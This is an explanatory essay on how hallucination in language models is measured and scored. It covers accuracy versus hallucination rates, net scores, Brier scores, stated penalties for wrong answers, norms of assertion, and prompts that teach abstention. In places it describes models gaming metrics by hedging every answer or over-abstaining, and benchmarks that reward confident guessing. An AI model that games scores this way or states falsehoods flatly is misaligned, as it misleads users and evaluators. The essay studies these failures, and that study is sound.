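share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of responses that were not fully correct, so 0.43 × 0.86, or about 37%, of all responses were wrong. The remaining 6% were partially correct or contained no answer. Reading 86% as the share of all responses that were wrong would more than double the model's apparent error rate.

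The same calculation for some older models in Jackson and colleagues' paper shows that the two measures can rank models differently:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate of the four, but it gave fewer wrong answers than Grok 4 or GPT-5, because it knew more.

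The company has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of Fable's answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of responses that were not correct, must therefore be roughly 57%.

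Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. Its wrong answers can't exceed 8% of all questions, so it makes fewer errors than Fable 5.2. It doesn't necessarily know more, because a model with very little knowledge can achieve a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer.

### What developers report

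Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three benchmarks of factual knowledge, all run without web search or other tools. Markers graded each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main measure was the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and the older Opus 4.6 got 41%.

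In our example, this net score would be 70 − 20, or 50, if the markers graded hedged errors as incorrect. If they graded them as uncertain, only confident errors would be subtracted, and the score would be higher unless many of the correct answers were hedged too. So the choice between the first two definitions can be hidden in the instructions to markers.

A net score can also hide a change in behaviour. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false answers has reason to prefer the older model, but a reader who saw only the net scores would think the two models were about equally good.

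OpenAI has counted errors in longer replies, where a single reply can contain many claims. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three figures for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
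| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two error rates for o3 differ by a factor of almost two, and neither is the share of replies that contain any mistake. If 12.7% of its claims were wrong and it made 7.7 correct ones per reply, it averaged about 1.1 wrong claims per reply. Yet only 22% of its replies contained a major one, so many of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in the same replies. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, which counts a reply as containing a hallucination if any claim is false, however minor, the share could be well above 22%. It is also useful to report the number of correct claims, because a model can lower its error count by saying less.

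Other figures come with much less explanation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. On 3 September, the page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model. A few hours later it listed 2%, and by the next day it listed 4.2% again. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test set-up.

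That may be true, but a few percentage points can make up most of a 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, complained that Astra's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of questions. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be 11 answers if there were 500 questions, but 1,100 if there were 50,000, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

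The Decoder reported that on AA-Omniscience, an outside test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in the original version, compared with 4% for two Gemini 4 models in version 1.1. The questions changed between versions, but it is hard to believe that this alone explains such a large drop, so the newer models must be much more likely to decline to answer. The Decoder defines the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which can't be quite right, since that share would always be 100%. It correctly adds that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

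### Hedging everything

Counting only confident errors seems easy to game. If our model added "I may be wrong" to all 900 of its answers, its rate of confident errors would fall from 15% to zero, but the same 200 answers would still be false.

A model can also lower its hallucination count under the other definitions by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. In Jackson and colleagues' original ranking, such a model would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth out of 36. The real models all attempted at least 42% of the questions. Declining to answer lowers a model's accuracy, so anyone who sees the accuracy next to the hallucination rate will notice. Hedging every answer is harder to detect, because our model would still have an accuracy of 70%.

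Yona and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal". Their definition requires *appropriate* qualification, and they have a way of measuring it. They take a model's confidence in an answer to be the share of repeated samples that don't contradict it. An answer's *decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give it on the basis of the wording alone. A reply is faithful to the extent that the two match:

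faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the reply.

Suppose "I may be wrong, but it was David Lynch" suggests a probability of 0.6, and the model names Lynch in every sample. The hedge then understates how strongly the model favours the answer by 0.4. On a strict reading, it isn't an appropriate qualification, so the error still counts as a hallucination. This answers the objection, but a marker can no longer identify a hallucination from the reply and the correct answer alone, and has to sample the model repeatedly for every hedged error.

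A model can also raise its faithfulness score by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues average faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, since the gap between its wording and its confidence averages 0.5. But a model that presented every answer as an even chance would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, above the leading models.

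A simpler check is to compare how often hedged and flat answers are wrong. Suppose that 100 of our model's 700 correct answers were hedged. Then 50 of its 150 hedged answers are wrong (33%), and 150 of its 750 flat answers are wrong (20%). Users learn something from the hedges, though not very much. If the model hedged everything, users would see 900 hedged answers, of which 22% were wrong, and would have no way to tell which ones to check first.

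The objection is therefore a strong argument against publishing the rate of confident errors alone, but a weaker one for going back to counting every false answer. That count treats a wrong guess such as "perhaps 4 May, but I'm guessing" as equal to an invented date stated as fact, so it gives developers no reason to teach models to warn their users. If developers also published separate error rates for hedged and unhedged answers, blanket hedging would be obvious because there would be no unhedged answers to report on.

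## How to score and word confident answers

A count of hallucinations uses very little of the information in a model's confidence. If the model states two wrong answers flatly, they count the same even if its confidence was 0.6 in one and 0.99 in the other. Scores calculated from the confidence itself penalize the second mistake more.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score of this kind in 1950, for weather forecasts. For N answers it is

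Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − o_i)²,

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

Models A and B, the two perfectly calibrated models that each get 95 of 100 answers right, have different Brier scores. Model A gives all its answers 0.95, and model B gives 90 of them 1.0 and the other ten 0.5:

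A: (95 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.0475

B: (90 × 0² + 10 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.025

Since both models are equally accurate and calibrated, B's better score comes entirely from its better discrimination.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a model's credence in an answer is p and it states a confidence of r. Its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is lowest when r = p, so the model can't expect to gain by exaggerating or understating. But it may not lose much either. If model A claimed to be certain of all its answers, its score would go from 0.0475 to only 0.05. For a model that is nearly always right, the Brier score barely distinguishes 95% confidence from certainty.

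A model could also get a perfect Brier score by answering every question wrong and giving each answer a confidence of 0. Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of calibration error, which some benchmarks report as a sign of hallucination. A report of either measure should include the model's accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models ignore confidence. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is.

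Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader may consider "I don't know" unhelpful and give it 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

They also ran two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows each model's net score if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns:

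| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had apparently scored lower only because it declined to guess.

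Kalai and colleagues conclude that models keep hallucinating partly because developers select them by scores like these. The incentive is real, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing it explains.

### Errors from clean data

Guessing starts before anyone grades the model. Kalai and colleagues' proof that even error-free training text leads to errors compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors, and use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small,

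rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements.

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A judge can then do little better than chance, so it misjudges about half the statements. A model that names a date has about twice that error rate, so it will almost always name a wrong one.

The proof then uses a method found by Alan Turing to estimate how often the model will be asked such questions. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. The share of facts that occur once therefore sets a rough minimum for the rate of false answers.

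A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then it would no longer resemble the text it was trained to imitate. Pretraining pushes the total probability a model gives to likely-looking statements towards how often those statements appear in the text. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, and say that finished models should lack it because they shouldn't hallucinate. A model can lack it and still be calibrated in another sense, where the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

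### A stated penalty

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty in advance. The tester chooses a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). As in the calculation of the Lockean threshold, a penalty of r makes answering worthwhile at any credence above r/(1 + r). With r = t/(1 − t), that is exactly t, so the model should answer only if its credence is above the threshold:

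| Threshold t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so that a model can choose to guess only when guessing is harmless.

They tested open rubrics on SimpleQA with four models that were among the best available in February 2026. They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The scores without and with the safeguard were:

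| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would drop it. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised every score. The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look because, with no penalty, the researchers used a different safeguard that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

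Stating the scoring rule also helped without any safeguard. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02 when they weren't told about the penalty, and 0.18 and 0.22 when the question included it. The models adjusted to the penalty, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

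### Full marks for luck

With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, model A answers everything and earns 95 − 5 × 9 = 50 points. Model B answers the 90 questions it is certain about, passes on the other ten and earns 90. With no penalty, model B would answer those ten too, and both models would earn 95. Penalties therefore reward discrimination, as the Brier score does.

The two are in fact closely related. We can rescale the points so that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. If the tester picks t at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, its average score will be

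(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2.

This is about 0.951 for model A and 0.963 for model B. A tester who tries every threshold measures only accuracy and the quality of the model's credences.

Scoring answers against a confidence threshold doesn't take into account whether the model knows the answer. A model with a credence of 0.9993 that a stranger wasn't born on 29 February should say so even at a threshold of 0.999, though it doesn't know. Lewis's timid student, who knows the answer but has little confidence in it, should abstain at a threshold of 0.75. A correct answer earns the same point whether the model got it from a typing error or learned it from a reliable source.

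Defenders of the credence view will see nothing wrong with this, since the film club's poster is just as accurate either way. Anyone who wants a model to answer only from knowledge needs a further test, because no choice of t is enough.

### Rules for flat answers

A scoring rule can determine when a model should answer, but how to word the answer is a separate choice. "David Fincher" and "probably David Fincher" might express the same credence, and philosophers have argued for decades about when the version without "probably" is proper.

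Williamson's rule is that one must "assert that p only if one knows that p". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for it. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, though it could easily be true. If someone says that John is in his office, a listener can fairly ask "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. When asked whether John is in his office, people who can't say reply "I don't know", although the question was about John. All of this makes sense if people who say something flatly present themselves as knowing it. The rule also explains why people hesitate to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose.

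The rule looks too strict in other cases. Matthew Weiner points to predictions, which people often make flatly without knowing that they will come true. He prefers a rule that requires only truth. Others would allow any statement that the speaker justifiably believes, or that it is reasonable to believe. For our model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.95 in each of its hundred answers, the main candidates have these results:

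| State something flatly only if... | The 95 true answers | The five false answers |
|---|---|---|
| you know it | Allowed if the model knows them | Forbidden |
| it is true | Allowed | Forbidden |
| you justifiably believe it | Allowed if justified | Allowed if justified |
| your credence is at least 0.9 | Allowed | Allowed |
| you are certain of it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first two rules treat true and false answers differently, but the model is equally confident in all of them and has no internal way to check which are true. It therefore can't follow an instruction to leave out exactly the five false ones.

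Williamson can reply that someone may break a rule without being able to tell. A driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer has broken the law but has a good excuse. Likewise, a speaker who asserts something false while reasonably believing they know it breaks the rule but isn't to blame. Critics object that this gives "proper" two meanings. A gentler version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* permits speakers to assert what they rationally believe, but says they must know it to assert it *well*. On that version, the five false answers were permissible but not good.

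A developer would train a model in nearly the same way under the knowledge rule and the justified-belief rule, because a model can aim at knowledge only by looking for good support. Both rules differ from the credence rule on lottery-like answers. A model that follows the credence rule may say flatly that a stranger wasn't born on 29 February. Under the knowledge rule, it should say "almost certainly not" and give the reason.

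Models have also broken the knowledge rule when they had grounds to abstain. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The model could not have checked the dates against the world, but three different answers suggest that its intrinsic confidence in each was low, in which case a credence rule would also have forbidden them.

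The standard for giving a confident answer may depend on the setting. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, imagine asking friends how long you have to file a claim after an accident. A friend who has watched a lot of courtroom dramas should say "I don't know", while one who has just filed a claim in the same court may reasonably answer, though both might be equally confident. Some philosophers accordingly let the standard for assertion vary with the context, and Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that any special rule governs assertion.

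### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a standard called *faithful uncertainty*, which a model could meet without access to the truth. It requires the model's wording to match its intrinsic confidence, and their faithfulness score measures that match. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

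Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.6 in each of a hundred answers, and 60 of them are right. To avoid the 40 errors by abstaining, it would have to withhold all hundred answers, because its confidence is the same in the right and wrong ones. If its wording faithfully reflects its confidence, it can give all hundred as likely guesses, and users get the 60 correct answers with a warning that any answer may be wrong.

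The standard permits what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". A model that names Houston as the capital of Texas in every sample would be faithful if it gave that answer without hedging. Yona and colleagues still count the answer as a hallucination because it is a confident error, but correcting it requires the model to learn that the capital is Austin, which better wording can't achieve. Our model can state its hundred answers with 95% confidence and be faithful about all of them, including the five false ones.

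This makes faithful uncertainty easier to achieve than the knowledge rule, but less useful on its own. Users who hear "I'm confident" want to know whether the answer is true, not whether the model would repeat it. The wording helps them only as far as the model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated, so a faithful model with badly calibrated confidence would still mislead them.

Which measure of confidence the wording should match is also less clear than Yona and colleagues suggest. They use agreement between repeated answers, but in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on small models, different measures of confidence disagreed. A developer has to choose one, and a reply whose wording matches the agreement between repeated answers can still misrepresent the confidence a probe measures.

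Some users may prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can limit its hedging to where it matters, for example by flagging one date in a long biography as uncertain.

### "Know" and "believe"

To choose between "I know" and "I believe", a model needs some grasp of the difference. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in *Belief in the Machine* and found that the models only weakly grasped that knowing something requires it to be true. The models also had trouble with people's false beliefs. If a user wrote "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?", the right answer was always yes, but models answered yes less often when X was false. The published version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the newest models were over 90% reliable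 at telling true statements from false ones but still had trouble with people's false beliefs.

A later experiment gives a less alarming explanation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open models the same kind of question, using 18 expressions instead of just "believe". On average, the models were 28 percentage points more accurate about true claims than false ones with "I believe", and 50 points more accurate with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate about true claims than false ones.

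In about 43% of the written reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question about the person's belief. When the claim was false, those replies were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Adding an instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", while an instruction to check them lowered it to 37%. So the models could usually keep a person's belief apart from the truth once the task was clear. But Nguyen and Salim didn't test "know", so their results don't apply to the finding about knowledge and truth.

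Models also pick up the doubt that "think" can suggest. *Belief in the Machine* dealt with a user's own beliefs, but *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared people with 41 open models on what somebody else believes. Both people and models leaned towards attributing a false belief to that person when the question used "thinks". Saying that John thinks the keys are in the drawer can hint that they aren't. A model that writes "I think it was David Fincher" may therefore convey more doubt than it has.

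Zheng, Cao and colleagues (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026) asked which rule of assertion models expect speakers to follow. They showed 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Models usually found these odder than ordinary sentences but less odd than contradictions, as people do. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted such a sentence 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second half as her own comment. So the models were responding to what the speaker was doing as well as to her words.

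In one situation Zheng and colleagues gave to language models, a woman called Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that she might say it isn't safe. Overall, most models' answers fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what you have justification for". The study didn't test the knowledge rule. It also measured the models' predictions about Robin, which may not match the models' own assertions.

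In *AssertBench* (2025), most models stood more firmly by facts they had got wrong when first asked neutrally than by facts they had got right. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse. If newer models still behaved like the majority, firm wording would be a misleading sign of knowledge.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to get more abstentions is to ask for them. Zong and colleagues compared several prompts on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld an error or a correct answer. In the method they call I-CALM, the prompt asks for a confidence figure, sets out principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announces payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile above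 a credence of 0.7. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |

The plain request removed most errors but also more than half of the correct answers. The small Llama 3 8B model abstained even more, answering only 0.2% of the questions. The word "uncertain" doesn't specify a threshold, so each model applies its own.

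I-CALM kept more of GPT-5 mini's correct answers, but withholding the model's least confident answers worked slightly better. Across three models, I-CALM's abstentions were on average 28.7% better targeted than those of the strongest alternative. Zong and colleagues cite Williamson's rule as a reason for including the principles. These improved the targeting somewhat, but the announced payoff for abstaining made the biggest difference.

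Training a model to abstain has a problem that prompting avoids. Developers usually train with examples that are fixed in advance. Suppose one example answers "I don't know" when asked who directed an obscure film. If the model has learned the director's name, the example trains it to deny having the answer. An example that gives a name the model hasn't learned trains it to state things it hasn't learned. As Yona and colleagues point out, the right response depends on what the model has learned at that point, which changes during training. Developers would have to keep testing the model and rewriting the examples.

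A model may also learn to express uncertainty in a way that doesn't depend on its own confidence. It could hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would look right most of the time. Researchers could test for this by teaching the model a few facts about an obscure person until it answers consistently. If it still hedges about that person, its hedges depend on the name rather than its confidence.

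A single phrase for uncertainty may not be enough, because a model can be unsure for different reasons and the user needs to respond differently to each. If the model has forgotten a date, it can say "I don't recall when the film came out," and the user can look it up. If the question is ambiguous, it can say "It depends which version you mean," and the user can ask a clearer question.

### What to report

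Anyone who publishes a confidence figure should state how they measured it, for instance "the share of 20 answers that agreed, at a temperature of 1" or "the percentage the model stated". What else a report needs depends on what its readers think a confident answer is:

| View | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Degrees of confidence are enough | Accuracy, calibration, discrimination, and scores at several stated penalties |
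| Knowledge comes from a reliable process | Accuracy for each kind of question, with the kinds chosen beforehand |
| Knowledge must be safe | The share of true answers that stay true after small changes to the question |
| Knowledge needs proper grounds | The share of true answers with support that somebody has checked |
| Knowers can tell that they know | The number of errors among the most confident answers |
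| Models believe nothing | False flat answers, false hedged answers and abstentions, as shares of all questions |

The counts in the last row are easy to compute and belong in every report, because a model can improve any one at the expense of another. For discrimination, Yona and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how many correct answers the model must withhold to reach each error rate. They also want developers who report fewer hallucinations to compare the old and new models at the same error rate, since the new model may hallucinate less only because it declines more questions.

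Support takes the most work to check, and published reports rarely include it. A developer could check a random sample of 200 true flat answers by looking for the sources behind them and testing whether each answer changes when the relevant facts in the prompt do. If 12 of the 200 were lucky, an estimated 6% of all the model's true flat answers would be lucky, give or take about three percentage points.
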